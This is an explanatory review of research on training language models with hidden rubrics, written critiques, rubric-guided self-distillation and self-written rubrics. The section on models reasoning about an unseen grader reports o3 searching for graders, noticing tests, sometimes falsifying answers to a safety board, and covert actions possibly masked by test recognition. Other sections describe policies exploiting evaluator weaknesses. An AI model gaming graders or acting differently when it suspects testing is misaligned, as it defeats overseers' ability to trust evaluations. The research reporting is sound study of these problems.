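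In the story-picking test, the writer and the judge had the same information. A private rubric widens any existing gap between the evaluator and the policy by giving the evaluator information the policy lacks, such as the recommended first dose of bicarbonate. Other material that only the judge sees can do the same, and Bhattarai and colleagues mention a patient's chart and a code repository as examples.

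Hiding information from the policy is useful only within limits. If a criterion requires a fact from the chart that the policy has no way to work out, the policy can earn the point only by guessing, and training will reinforce lucky guesses. When Goel and colleagues extracted rubrics from research papers, they therefore told the rubric-writing model to leave out specific numerical results that nobody could have predicted before doing the research.

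### Training AI co-scientists

Goel and colleagues ran the fullest test of whether a model can improve under an evaluator no stronger than itself. Llama 4 Maverick looked for up to three insights in each research paper. For each insight, it wrote a research goal that described the problem the researchers had faced. It also wrote fifteen candidate criteria and a summary of the paper's solution. Claude Sonnet 4 then cut the criteria to ten and kept the best goal from each paper. This produced 6,872 training goals from machine-learning conference papers, with separate sets from medical papers and from preprints in eight quantitative fields.

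The policy was Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion weights but uses about 3 billion for each token. It wrote eight plans from the goal alone. A frozen copy of the same model graded each plan using the goal, the ten criteria, the reference solution and the seven guidelines. For each criterion, it listed any guidelines that the relevant part of the plan broke, and the criterion counted as satisfied only if the list was empty. It also had to list the plan's weaknesses before marking anything, because Goel and colleagues had found that models small enough for them to run themselves graded too leniently.

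Rubrics reward long answers, since a longer plan is likelier to touch on each criterion. The policy could reason at any length before answering, but the plan itself had a hard limit of 750 words:

reward = share of criteria satisfied − 1 if the plan is too long or wrongly formatted

A plan that broke the limit could therefore score no more than zero, however good it was.

#### What the ablations isolate

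To see which parts mattered, Goel and colleagues trained a smaller policy, Qwen3-4B, in several ways. Claude Sonnet 4 then graded the plans against the rubrics for a separate set of goals:

| Training of the 4B policy | Criteria satisfied |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0% |
| Imitation of the reference solutions | 3.4% |
| Rubric rewards from a 4B evaluator | 21.7% |
| The same, but the evaluator has no reference solution | 20.0% |
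| Rubric rewards from a 30B evaluator | 23.3% |
| The same, without the penalty for drifting from the original model (the full method) | 29.7% |
| Full method, but the evaluator has no goal-specific rubric | 20.9% |
| Full method, but the evaluator has no general guidelines | 19.8% |
| Full method, without filtering the training goals | 28.8% |

The rise from 12.0% to 21.7% is the clearest evidence that a model can learn from an evaluator no stronger than itself, because the 4B model was its own evaluator. A stronger evaluator seems to help a little, but the runs with the 30B evaluator lasted 200 steps and those with the 4B evaluator only 100, so the longer training may explain some of the difference.

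The policy improved by 17.7 points with the private rubric and 8.9 without it, so the rubric accounts for about half of the full method's gain. The measurement is somewhat biased towards the rubric because the test goals had rubrics of the same kind. When reference judges (stronger models used only to check results) compared the plans by the standards of the human study, they picked the full method over guidelines alone 63.4% of the time, but only 16.2% of the time on feasibility.

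Imitating the reference solutions failed badly. The policy learned their style, even their opening words, and began to miss requirements stated in the goal. The solutions were vague summaries that satisfied only 24.1% of the criteria, so this result is weak evidence about how well imitating good plans would work.

The experiment shows that training with a private rubric works. But none of these variants gave the policy the rubric, so the comparison by Zhou and colleagues is better evidence about the effect of hiding it.

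#### What the experts preferred

Goel and colleagues recruited 25 machine-learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, to compare plans from the original and trained 30B models. Three experts compared the plans for each of 100 goals and had 45 minutes for each comparison, or 225 hours in total.

| Question | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Addresses the requirements | 77.1% |
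| Soundness of the investigation | 72.5% |
| Likely research outcomes | 73.4% |
| Clear to carry out | 43.7% |
| Feasibility, without needless complexity | 36.4% |

On the 33 goals where all three experts agreed on which plan was better overall, they preferred the trained model's plan on 31. Its average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 on a ten-point scale, a smaller improvement than the 70% figure might suggest. The experts rated 84% of the rubric criteria as at least necessary for a good plan, so the rubrics were mostly sensible.

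The trained model did best where the rubrics were most explicit. Its plans covered more requirements and included more thorough experiments, but they were also more complicated. Cost and effort were among the seven guidelines, so the evaluator was supposed to penalise needless complexity, but it did this poorly. During training, the efficiency marks it gave went up, while Claude Sonnet 4's went down. A rubric can help an evaluator that is only as capable as the model check for a control experiment without helping it judge whether the experiment is worth the effort.

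#### When the scores came apart

Hiding the criteria did not stop the policy from learning what the evaluator would overvalue. The Qwen evaluator's overall scores rose throughout training, but after about step 120, Claude Sonnet 4's scores stopped rising with them. Later plans contained more unnecessary detail, which may have misled the Qwen evaluator. Goel and colleagues used the model from step 100 for their main results, so the experts never saw the later plans.

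The reference judges were also imperfect. Goel and colleagues compared the majority verdict of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 with that of the experts, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The models' majority verdict scored 0.297, and GPT-5 alone scored 0.441. Claude Sonnet 4, which was used to produce the ablation results and choose step 100, scored 0.076 and agreed with the experts on half of the goals.

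The jury and the experts disagreed partly because they applied different standards. The experts gave credit for a criterion if the plan addressed it even imperfectly. On the trained model's plans, the jury accepted only about 35% of the criteria that the experts had marked as satisfied, but it agreed with about 97% of their failing marks. The ablations are much weaker evidence than the human study, although a uniformly strict judge can still rank methods correctly.

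The same doubt applies to the results outside machine learning, where no experts took part. The jury's rubric scores rose by a relative 12–22% across the three fields. But when Claude Sonnet 4 compared medical plans directly, without scoring them on the goal-specific criteria, it preferred the trained model's plans only 28.5% of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini preferred them 60.7% and 69.1% of the time.

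One result from the other fields helps explain how a policy can learn from criteria that it never sees and that may not recur. The model trained on medical goals improved by 15% on machine-learning goals, and on preprints it did better than the model trained on preprints. It can't have learned the criteria for those goals, so it presumably learned habits that many rubrics reward, such as specifying details and testing alternative explanations.

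### Working out a rubric from its scores

A capable model can infer much of a hidden rubric from enough scores. Girit, Shor and colleagues (2026) at Fulcrum, a research group that studies AI agents, built a task around this in *Inverse Rubric Optimization*. They generated five poetry rubrics inspired by the styles of various poets, including Milton, and gave each to a judge, Claude Opus 4.6. The rubrics award partial credit, so a model can raise its score by discovering just one feature of the preferred style.

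An agent that can't see the rubric writes guidelines for poems. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, follows the guidelines to write poems on set topics, and the judge scores them. Each score uses one label from a fixed budget, which was 10,000 in the largest runs. The agent can study the results and submit new guidelines until it runs out of labels or decides to stop. Haiku then follows the final guidelines to write poems on new topics, and the judge scores those too.

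Some judges give higher marks than others, so Girit and colleagues put the scores on a common scale:

normalised score = (score − blind mean) ÷ (rubric-visible mean − blind mean)

The blind mean is the average score with no guidance, and the rubric-visible mean is the average when the rubric is available. If these were 3 and 7, guidelines that scored 6 would get 0.75 because they closed three quarters of the gap. A score above 1 is possible because seeing the rubric doesn't guarantee the best possible poems.

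In one run, the agent was Claude Fable 5, with a budget of 1,000 labels and the Milton judge, the hardest of the five. It first tried different styles. A request for generally skilled poetry scored 3.3, contemporary free verse 3.0 and high Romantic verse 4.1. It then looked for features that separated high-scoring poems from low-scoring ones and added the promising features to its guidelines, which raised scores to about 6. Scores fell to between 3.4 and 5.2 in the counter-tests that followed. The final guidelines averaged 6.19 on new topics, which closed 91% of the gap. The run used only 478 of the 1,000 labels, over 36 batches.

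Girit and colleagues chose this run as an illustration, so 91% isn't a typical result. Across all the judges, more labels generally led to better scores, although Fable 5 did no better with the largest budget than with smaller ones.

The agent in this task optimised a prompt and no model's weights changed, so the task is an imperfect guide to what happens in training. The agent could read each poem beside its score and test explicit hypotheses, whereas a policy trained with GRPO is not shown its scores. All 478 scores also came from the same rubric. When every question has its own rubric, sixteen answers to one question reveal little about that question's criteria, though thousands of answers across many questions can reveal what the rubrics have in common. A short list of criteria that applies to every prompt should therefore be much easier to infer than prompt-specific rubrics, and so should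 an evaluator's habits, which also affect every prompt.

That last possibility matters because scores reflect what the evaluator rewards in practice, which may differ from the written criteria. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) recovered the preferences of reward models, which learn from people's choices between pairs of answers and have no written criteria. They trained a language model to write rubrics and rewarded it when a judge using the rubric made the same choices as the reward model. For one group of users, the rubrics reached about 76% agreement on new pairs, where guessing would give 50%. One rubric favoured concrete deliverables such as code and lists "even if minor inaccuracies" were present. It also favoured accepting the user's premise. Nobody had set out to reward either preference, but a policy trained on that reward model's scores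 could learn both.

### Models that reason about an unseen grader

Some models now speculate about grading in the reasoning they write before answering. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied this in OpenAI's o3 during a stretch of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. As this training went on, the model reasoned more about rewards, monitoring and hidden tests, even in tasks where the length of its reasoning hardly changed. It also searched more often for a grader in its environment. In alignment tests, the share of samples where it remarked that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

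As this reasoning increased, the rate of misconduct fluctuated with no clear net change in a test where the model could falsify its answers to a safety board. The model was also sometimes wrong about what the grader wanted. Such reasoning was rare in ordinary use, and reviewers confirmed it in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT responses.

A model could mention graders without acting on its guesses about them, so Højmark and colleagues tested for an effect on behaviour. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented articles and papers. In one copy's documents, graders reward a certain coding style and another authority, such as the developer, wants the opposite. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. If both copies follow the supposed grader, their code will differ sharply. For checkpoints from o3's training, this difference tended to grow during training. It stayed comparatively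 small when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities and left out the grader. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes.

These studies concern graders in general, and neither compares private rubrics with visible ones. But they suggest that a capable model that can't see the criteria may guess at them, perhaps wrongly, instead of concentrating on the task as hoped.

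### Teaching the rules openly

If a model is going to guess at the rules, a developer might do better to teach them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) described a method for safety training that does this while still using a judge with access to the written rules:

1. The developers put the relevant safety rules in the model's prompt and have it reason about them as it answers.
2. A judge that has the rules filters the answers.
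3. The developers remove the rules from the prompts and train the model on the remaining examples, including the reasoning. The model learns to recall the rules unaided.
4. Reinforcement learning follows, with the same judge supplying the reward.

In the last step, the rules are private only in that the judge has them and the prompt doesn't include them. The model has already learned what they say. OpenAI argued that earlier methods used such rules only to label training data, so models had to infer the intended behaviour from examples. It said this was inefficient and left the boundaries between acceptable and unacceptable answers poorly defined. The same objection applies, perhaps more strongly, to a policy that gets only a score.

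OpenAI reported that its o1 model, trained this way, was better than GPT-4o at refusing harmful requests and less likely to refuse harmless ones. The two models differed in many other ways, including o1's long reasoning before each answer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of disclosing the rules.

The case for disclosure also depends on what the criteria contain. A safety rule covers many requests, and a model that knows the rule still has to work out how to apply it to each one. The bicarbonate rubric, however, contains the answer to a single question, so teaching a model its text would mostly teach it one dose. A developer could reasonably disclose a general principle behind the rubric, that some imbalances are dangerous to correct too quickly.

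Even teaching the rules openly doesn't remove the problem of models reasoning about graders. In OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, researchers used the same approach to teach o3 rules against covert misconduct, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. They cautioned that part of the drop might be due to the model getting better at recognising tests.

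## Training on written critiques instead of scores alone

Besides scoring an answer, an evaluator can write a critique of it. If an answer to the bicarbonate question prescribes the full 780 mEq, the evaluator can explain that the formula is right, but that giving the whole amount in four hours risks overcorrection and the first dose should be much smaller. Because the critique identifies the mistake and suggests a fix, it is useful even when all sixteen answers make the same mistake and get the same score, which gives GRPO no training signal.

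Critiques are available only during training, but users want a good answer the first time. A model can get very good at using critiques without getting better at first answers. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) used ordinary GRPO to train a model to find the shortest path through small grids in two attempts, with a critique in between. The trained model succeeded 84% of the time on its second attempt but only 38% on its first, the same rate as a model trained without critiques.

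### Learning from the revised answer

Song and colleagues propose two methods that aim at the first attempt. Both start the same way:

1. The policy answers the question.
2. The evaluator reads the question and the answer and writes a critique of under 200 words.
3. The policy receives the question, its own answer and the critique, and writes a revised answer. Its instructions are to write a fresh solution that never mentions the critique.
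4. A program or a judge scores both answers.

The first method is a form of self-distillation, which means training a model to answer without some extra context as it would answer with it. The policy wrote the revised answer after reading a critique, but the update treats that answer as a reply to the question alone. Training raises

average of A × log p(revised answer | question)

where p is the probability that the policy would write the revised answer if it saw only the question, and

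A = reward of the revised answer − average reward of the group's first answers

A revision that scores better than the typical first answer becomes more probable as a first answer. One that scores worse becomes less probable.

Ordinary GRPO would compare each revision with the average revision, and that works badly here. Suppose answers are simply right or wrong, and revisions are right with probability p in groups of N. All the revisions in a group earn the same reward with probability

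p^N + (1 − p)^N

If revisions succeed 95% of the time and groups have eight answers, this comes to about 0.66. About two thirds of the groups would then have identical rewards and provide no training signal. Better critiques would increase that share, to 92% at a 99% success rate. Yet the policy may still have a lot to learn from those groups, because its first answers could be mostly wrong.

Comparing each revision's score with the average score of the first answers avoids this. If two of the eight first answers are right, their average is 0.25, and every correct revision has an advantage of 0.75. The signal fades only as the first answers become as good as the revisions, or if the critiques don't help at all. Song and colleagues also considered subtracting the score of each revision's own first draft. They expected that to be noisier, and it would give a correct revision no advantage if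 its draft was also right.

Song and colleagues accept one statistical flaw in the method. The policy would rarely have written the revision without the critique, so a strictly correct update would weight each revision by the ratio of its probability without the critique to its probability with it. That ratio is a product over every token, so it becomes unmanageable for long answers. On competition mathematics, its logarithm averaged about 142, a factor of more than 10^61. When Song and colleagues left out the weighting, training was more stable and gave better results. Zhou and colleagues took a similar shortcut with their fading hints.

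### Learning to predict the critique

The second method trains the policy to write the critique itself. Given a question and its own answer, the policy learns to assign a high probability to the words that the evaluator actually wrote. Training lowers

−log p(critique | question, answer)

while ordinary GRPO continues on both attempts. The policy doesn't learn to imitate any revised answer.

Song and colleagues argue that learning to predict critiques should improve a model's first answers because the same weights do both jobs. If a policy solves one problem in a thousand, it needs on the order of a thousand attempts before the rewards give a reliable direction for even one component of the update. With critiques, it can learn something from every failed attempt. They prove, for a simplified model of early training, that critique prediction changes parts of the policy's internal representation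 that rewards barely affect, but they don't prove that the answers get better.

A policy trained this way can also criticise its own drafts after training. When Song and colleagues let it revise for up to five rounds, it improved more than policies trained on rewards alone, though most of the benefit came in the first few rounds.

### Results on first attempts

The policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with eight billion weights. The evaluator was Qwen3-235B, with 235 billion. In Knights and Knaves, the policy has to work out which of five islanders always tell the truth and which always lie. Binary Matrix asks for the distance from each cell of a grid to the nearest zero, and LitBench asks for stories, which a language model grades from 1 to 10. All the scores below are for first attempts, with no critique:

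| Task | Before training | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | Trained toward revisions | Trained to predict critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.950 | 0.976 | 0.978 |
| Shortest Path | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.830 | 0.905 |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 0.376 | 0.526 | 0.523 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
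| LitBench | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The gains are large on two of the puzzles and on the stories, but only a few points on MATH500, where the training problems came from a different collection. Binary Matrix is unusual because ordinary GRPO with two attempts already reached 0.950. Practice with critiques can therefore sometimes improve first answers without either special method.

To test whether the wording of the critiques mattered, Song and colleagues replaced each one with a single sentence stating whether the previous answer was correct. The policy trained toward revisions then did worse on both attempts on Knights and Knaves and on MATH500, which suggests that the critiques provided useful information beyond whether the answer was correct.

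The comparison with GRPO is less fair than it looks, though, because the GRPO policy with one attempt had no help from a model almost thirty times its size. No baseline was trained on the large model's own solutions, which would have been another way to use it. The results show that critiques can transfer much of a stronger model's knowledge, but not that they are the best way to transfer it.

The evaluator did not have a private rubric either. The prompt that Song and colleagues print in their appendix describes it as an expert grader of mathematics and logic, and gives it the problem and the policy's solution. The prompt contains no reference answer or criteria, and they print no separate prompt for the stories. The evaluator's advantage on the puzzles was therefore its greater ability. This leaves open whether an evaluator of ordinary ability could write equally useful critiques if it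 had a rubric.

### From rubric marks to usable suggestions

A rubric doesn't automatically yield a good critique. An evaluator can mark "explains why the first correction is only partial" as unmet, but the policy still needs to know what to add and where. In *CriticGen*, Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained models to turn rubrics into good critiques.

One model reads a question and an answer and writes a rubric for that pair, describing what each score from 0 to 5 means. A second model takes one criterion at a time and produces, in this order, a score, a reason for it, a suggested edit and a rewritten answer. For a geometry problem, the reason might be that the solution allows a negative length, and the suggested edit would be to add a step before the conclusion that rules out negative values.

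GPT-5 wrote the training examples, about 1.2 million of them for the second model, mostly on mathematical and other reasoning problems. Du and colleagues kept an example only if Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with its score. Human raters found the resulting rubrics more relevant than a fixed checklist of similar length (3.97 against 3.33 on a five-point scale) and slightly more complete (4.24 against 4.03). The suggestions were also much closer to GPT-5's than any baseline's were.

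The rewritten answers scored higher than the originals 73% of the time, the same 20% and lower 7%. But GPT-5 did this scoring, and it had also written the examples that the model learned from. It scored each rewrite only on the criterion that the rewrite was meant to address, so a rewrite that fixed one fault and introduced another could still count as an improvement.

Du and colleagues trained only the models that write the feedback. The second model carried out its own suggestions, and no separate policy learned from them. Their work is evidence that a fairly small model can learn to turn criteria into specific advice, but they did not test how much a policy would gain from that advice.

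### When the critique gives the answer away

When a critique is specific enough to follow, the policy can often copy the answer from it. If the critique of the bicarbonate answer includes "start with about 150 mEq", it reveals a criterion from the private rubric, and the revised answer will meet that criterion whether or not the policy has learned anything about overcorrection.

Two of the examples that Song and colleagues print show this clearly. In one, the policy had wrongly answered that a grid was impossible to cross. The critique listed every cell on the way to the destination, and the revised answer followed the list. In the other, the policy had set up a problem correctly but added 54,872 and 1,969 incorrectly. The critique gave the sum, 56,841. In its revised answer the policy first got 56,861, then wrote "No, we must do it precisely" and gave the evaluator's number. An update based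 on that revision would reinforce both the second addition error and a correct figure that the policy hadn't worked out.

In a third, subtler example, the critique of a Knights and Knaves answer gave advice about method, such as testing assumptions for contradictions, without revealing who was lying. The revised answer named all five islanders correctly, but its fourteen steps consist only of a plan to search for contradictions, followed by the result. The solution still earns full marks because the reward depends on the final answer.

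The success rate of revised answers is therefore weak evidence of learning. The scores in the table above are better evidence because they come from first attempts at new problems, where the policy had no critique to copy. Leaked answers must have spoiled some training examples, but they can't explain a rise from 0.058 to 0.880 on puzzles the policy had never seen.

The same check is harder to apply to rubrics that contain many facts specific to one question. A policy could learn "150 mEq" for one patient from a critique that leaked the rubric, yet give no safer answers about the next patient. A developer would have to test the policy on questions with different facts, preferably ones where a memorised figure would be wrong.

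An evaluator could also give only a hint, such as the question "What happens if the acidity falls too fast?" That would leave the policy something to work out, but a small model might not improve its answer at all. Song and colleagues compared full critiques with a bare verdict, which reveals almost nothing, and the policy learned less from the verdict. They did not test critiques that reveal an intermediate amount, and the best critiques probably fall in that range.

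### The same model as its own teacher

A model can learn from a rubric's text without an evaluator. The model gives much better answers when it can read the rubric, so a copy with the rubric can act as a teacher for a copy without it.

The teacher doesn't write an answer. The policy sees only the question and writes one, and the teacher, with the rubric in its prompt, then reads that answer token by token. At each position it produces its own probabilities for the next token. Suppose the policy has written "Over the first four hours, give" and is about to continue with "780". The teacher has seen the criterion about 150 mEq, so it assigns "150" a higher probability at that point. Training moves the policy's probabilities toward the teacher's at every position:

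loss = average over positions of D(policy's next-token probabilities, teacher's next-token probabilities)

D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Each token gets its own correction, whereas GRPO gives the whole answer a single number. Training needs only one answer per question because there is no group to compare, and nobody has to pay for grading.

Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, compared this with GRPO on four Qwen models of three to eight billion weights. The teacher was a frozen copy of each starting model. Under GRPO, the policy wrote sixteen answers per question and GPT-4o-mini graded them. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, graded the final results. The average gains over the starting models were almost the same:

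| | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +5.9 points | +4.5 points |
| Self-distillation | +6.1 points | +4.9 points |
| Grading calls that GRPO needed | about 1.0 million | about 1.6 million |

Rezaei and colleagues ran most configurations only once and treat the two methods as equally good. The savings are clearer than any difference in quality. On the two older models, self-distillation also produced much shorter answers. In an audit of one of these models, a language model counted and checked the medical claims in each answer. The reported averages imply that false claims rose from about 5 per answer before training to about 17 after GRPO and 9 after self-distillation.

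GRPO improves with a better grader. When GPT-OSS-120B replaced GPT-4o-mini as the grader for one of the models, GRPO matched self-distillation on medical questions and beat it on science, 39.2 to 35.9. Self-distillation can't improve this way because it is limited by what the starting model can do when given the rubric.

It also falls far short of that limit. Putting the rubric in the prompt raised scores by about 45 points on medical questions and 33 on science. Training recovered roughly 20% of the medical gain and 11% of the science gain. These shares are approximate because the starting models' scores differ somewhat between the two measurements.

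This method has its own form of leakage. Some models reason before they answer, and a teacher given the rubric may refer to it in that reasoning. The policy would then learn to mention criteria it isn't given. Rezaei and colleagues computed the loss only on the final answer, which raised scores by 2 to 4 points.

#### A rubric or a model answer

Bablani, Gupta and Chen (2026), in *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation*, asked what the teacher should see. They trained on 2,000 HealthBench conversations, tested on 2,500 others, and gave the teacher either the physicians' criteria or a single good answer. For each kind of teacher, they tried four variants of the training procedure. The table gives the best one:

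| Model | Before training | GRPO | Teacher with a good answer | Teacher with the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.9% | 19.3% | 17.2% | 21.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.9% | 26.8% | 27.4% | 34.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.1% | 11.6% | 13.4% | 21.3% |

All four rubric variants beat GRPO on all three models, using one answer per question where GRPO used eight. On a second test, about scientific research, the scores were 66.6% with the rubric, 64.2% with the good answer and 57.6% with GRPO.

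Bablani and colleagues argue that rubrics work better than reference answers because a reference is only one of many acceptable answers. The policy's own draft usually takes a different route, so a teacher that has seen the reference can add little. In measurements made before any training, the rubric shifted the teacher's probabilities on the policy's drafts 1.7 times as much as the reference answer did. The reference had by far the larger effect on the text of the reference answer itself, but the policy doesn't train on that text.

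The 7B model needed to train on its own drafts. When it trained instead on answers written by the teacher, which could read the rubric, its score fell to 15.4%, below where it started. Song and colleagues succeeded in training on revisions written with a critique in view, but those revisions started from the policy's own first drafts, and a reward was used to choose which ones to reinforce. These differences could explain the different results.

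The GRPO results here look suspiciously weak. GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's HealthBench score by only 2.4 points, while in experiments by Zhou and colleagues, GRPO with a hidden rubric raised the same model's score by almost 29. The training settings and graders differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a better-tuned GRPO might well have closed the gap.

Mistakes in a rubric reach the policy under this method too, through the teacher's prompt. Bablani and colleagues used rubrics written by physicians and graded the results with rubrics of the same kind. They warn that their ranking may not hold if the rubrics are poor or don't match what the developer wants.

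### Criteria that produce no learning signal

A third possibility is to keep the evaluator and use the teacher only where scores fail. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CriPO*, describe two such failures with an example. The policy writes four answers, and the rubric has two criteria worth 3 points and two worth 1:

| Answer | A (3 points) | B (3 points) | C (1 point) | D (1 point) | Total | Advantage |
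|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Met | Met | | | 6 | +1.61 |
| 2 | Met | | Met | | 4 | −0.23 |
| 3 | | Met | Met | | 4 | −0.23 |
| 4 | Met | | | | 3 | −1.15 |

No answer meets criterion D, so the model can't learn it from the scores. Xia and colleagues call this an unexplored criterion. Two answers meet criterion C, but both score below average for other reasons, so the update discourages them along with whatever they did to satisfy C, which makes C a suppressed criterion. When the researchers trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical questions, more than a quarter of the questions had at least one suppressed criterion throughout training.

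For an unexplored criterion, the model receives the group's best answer and a list of the criteria that every answer missed, which amounts to a short critique. Acting as the teacher, it is asked to revise the answer. Training then moves the policy's probabilities toward the teacher's at the token positions where they differ most. In one batch, about 35% of the tokens accounted for 95% of the difference.

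For a suppressed criterion C, a teacher is instead told to rewrite the answer so that it no longer meets C. Any token to which this teacher assigns a very low probability is presumably part of what satisfied C, so training does not apply the negative advantage to it. In the example, no above-average answer meets C, so these tokens get a small positive advantage of 0.1 instead of −0.23.

The shielding is quite imprecise. Of the tokens it selected on medical questions, 44% were punctuation or formatting and only 22% carried subject matter. Xia and colleagues suggest that line breaks and connecting words help preserve the useful passages. The teacher may also often pick the wrong tokens.

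Even so, the method raised the average score over five benchmarks from 69.1 with GRPO to 72.4 for the larger of two models, and from 61.2 to 64.1 for the smaller, while training took about 7% longer. The problems it targeted shrank only a little. On the medical test questions, for example, the share with a suppressed criterion fell from 25.1% to 22.7% when the researchers added the shielding. Some of the improvement may therefore come from something else, such as the greater variety the method preserved in the policy's answers.

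### How long the teacher should stay

Xia and colleagues also tried self-distillation without GRPO, and both models scored worse than before training, by 3.0 and 4.1 points on average. *RELAY* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with a newer grader, GPT-5.1. Self-distillation improved the models on new questions from the collections they had trained on, but they scored lower than with GRPO in all four comparisons. On HealthBench, self-distillation lowered one model's score from 21.9 to 18.8 and the other's from 33.8 to 29.2.

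These results are hard to reconcile with the parity that Rezaei and colleagues found. The judge may explain part of the difference. Rezaei and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a fairly weak grader, and GRPO did better when they replaced it. The two less favourable studies used larger open-weight models to supply the rewards. HealthBench may also be a special case, because only Bablani and colleagues trained on its rubrics.

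Zheng and colleagues found that the teacher was more useful as temporary help. They add self-distillation to GRPO at the start, but only for answers that scored above their group's average or that had both a low score and zero advantage. When the policy stops getting closer to the teacher, they remove the teacher and continue with GRPO alone. On medical questions, the smaller model scored 46.8 with this method and 42.2 with GRPO throughout. They also reproduced Xia and colleagues' method, which beat GRPO in three of four comparisons and lost the other.

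To test the effect of removing the teacher, they took one partly trained policy and continued its training in different ways. Its score rose by another 5.1 points without the teacher and by 2.9 with the teacher at full strength. Each result comes from a single run, but a teacher that helps early and slows improvement later fits the pattern that Zhou and colleagues saw with hints in the prompt.

The policy was still far behind the teacher when the teacher stopped being useful. The teacher, which was the frozen starting model with the rubric in its prompt, scored 90.5 according to the training judge, while the policy scored 40.4 without the rubric. Zheng and colleagues take the gap as a reason to look for better ways of learning from the teacher. Part of the gap may be impossible to close, since no model could work out every criterion from the question alone.

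## Models that grade themselves and write their own criteria

Nearly all the rubrics described so far came from outside the policy, whether from doctors, reference answers or a larger model. Even when Goel and colleagues had a model grade its own plans, other models had drawn the criteria from published papers. Several methods from 2026 have the policy write the criteria too, which removes the need to get rubrics from elsewhere. But a model that puts the first dose at 780 mEq can write that dose into the rubric, earn reward for prescribing it and become more confident in a dangerous mistake.

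EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, could generate, test and rewrite its own problem-solving rules, but Ren and colleagues recount that its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and discarded unproductive rules. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) argues that every self-improving system relies on some substitute for human judgment and can improve only as far as that substitute allows. Recent methods differ mainly in what they use as the substitute.

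### EvoLM: criteria that tell two answers apart

*EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) trains one model, Qwen3-8B, both to answer questions and to write rubrics, with a different prompt for each job. Training switches between the two jobs every 50 steps. A much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, applies the rubrics, and its weights never change.

While the model trains as a policy, it works like this:

1. The model reads a question and writes a rubric for it, typically three or four weighted criteria.
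2. It answers the question eight times without the rubric in its prompt.
3. The small judge scores each answer from 0 to 1 against the rubric, and GRPO updates the weights.

While it trains as a rubric writer, the rubrics compete instead of the answers:

1. The researchers' program picks two answers to a question, one of which it presumes to be better.
2. The model writes several rubrics for the question.
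3. The judge scores both answers under each rubric, and GRPO reinforces the rubrics with the highest rewards.

A rubric's reward is

0.7 × (score of the better answer − score of the worse answer) + 0.3 × (1 if the format is valid, otherwise 0)

A rubric that gives the two answers 0.9 and 0.4 earns 0.35 + 0.3 = 0.65. One that gives both full marks earns only 0.3, so the model gains little by writing criteria that any answer would meet. Such criteria are a risk in other designs, such as *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), which rewards a model for satisfying its own criteria. The paper warns that the model could write a few trivial ones, and gives this as the reason for a reward that depends on the rubric's format. A separate reward scores the model's answers against reference rubrics.

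EvoLM's rubrics are private, but they come from the policy's own weights, so only the small judge can add knowledge from outside the model to the evaluation.

#### What makes an answer "better"

No person or stronger model says which answer in a pair is better. Li, Xin and colleagues tried three ways of deciding:

- An answer from the current policy counts as better than one from 20 to 100 training steps earlier.
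- The model looks at an answer, guesses what question it addresses and answers that question instead. The original answer counts as better than the new one.
- An answer written with a rubric in view counts as better than one written without it.

The paper describes a mixture of all three methods as the default. In its ablations, however, the headline result comes from the first method alone, and the mixture scores 1.5 points lower.

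Under the first method, a rubric is "correct" if it favours the newer answer. This is reasonable while training is improving the policy, but nothing in the loop checks whether the policy is improving. If the policy drifts towards longer or more confident answers, the rubric writer will earn reward for criteria that favour those traits. The next round of training would then push the policy further in the same direction.

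Training also changed the rubrics the model wrote. For a question about the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the model at first wrote five equally weighted criteria, such as "correctly calculates the maximum area". After training, it put 80% of the weight on one criterion, that the answer is 144. A small judge can check for a number much more reliably than it can check a proof, but the criterion is right only because the model solved the problem correctly while writing the rubric.

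#### Results against GPT-4.1 rubrics

Li, Xin and colleagues trained the same policy on rubrics from several sources, always with the same small judge:

| Who wrote the rubrics | Average of 12 benchmarks | HumanEval+ (coding) | AlpacaEval (open-ended requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 66.7 | 58.7 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, with no training in writing them | 67.5 | 73.7 | 45.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained first and then frozen (better of two versions) | 68.3 | 80.2 | 35.1 |
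| EvoLM | 69.3 | 86.2 | 42.2 |

EvoLM has the highest average, but its lead over GPT-4.1 comes almost entirely from one coding test, HumanEval+. Without that test, EvoLM averages 67.7 and GPT-4.1 averages 67.4. On AlpacaEval, the benchmark of open-ended requests, EvoLM did worse than either set of untrained rubrics. This weakness matters because open-ended requests are the main reason for using rubrics.

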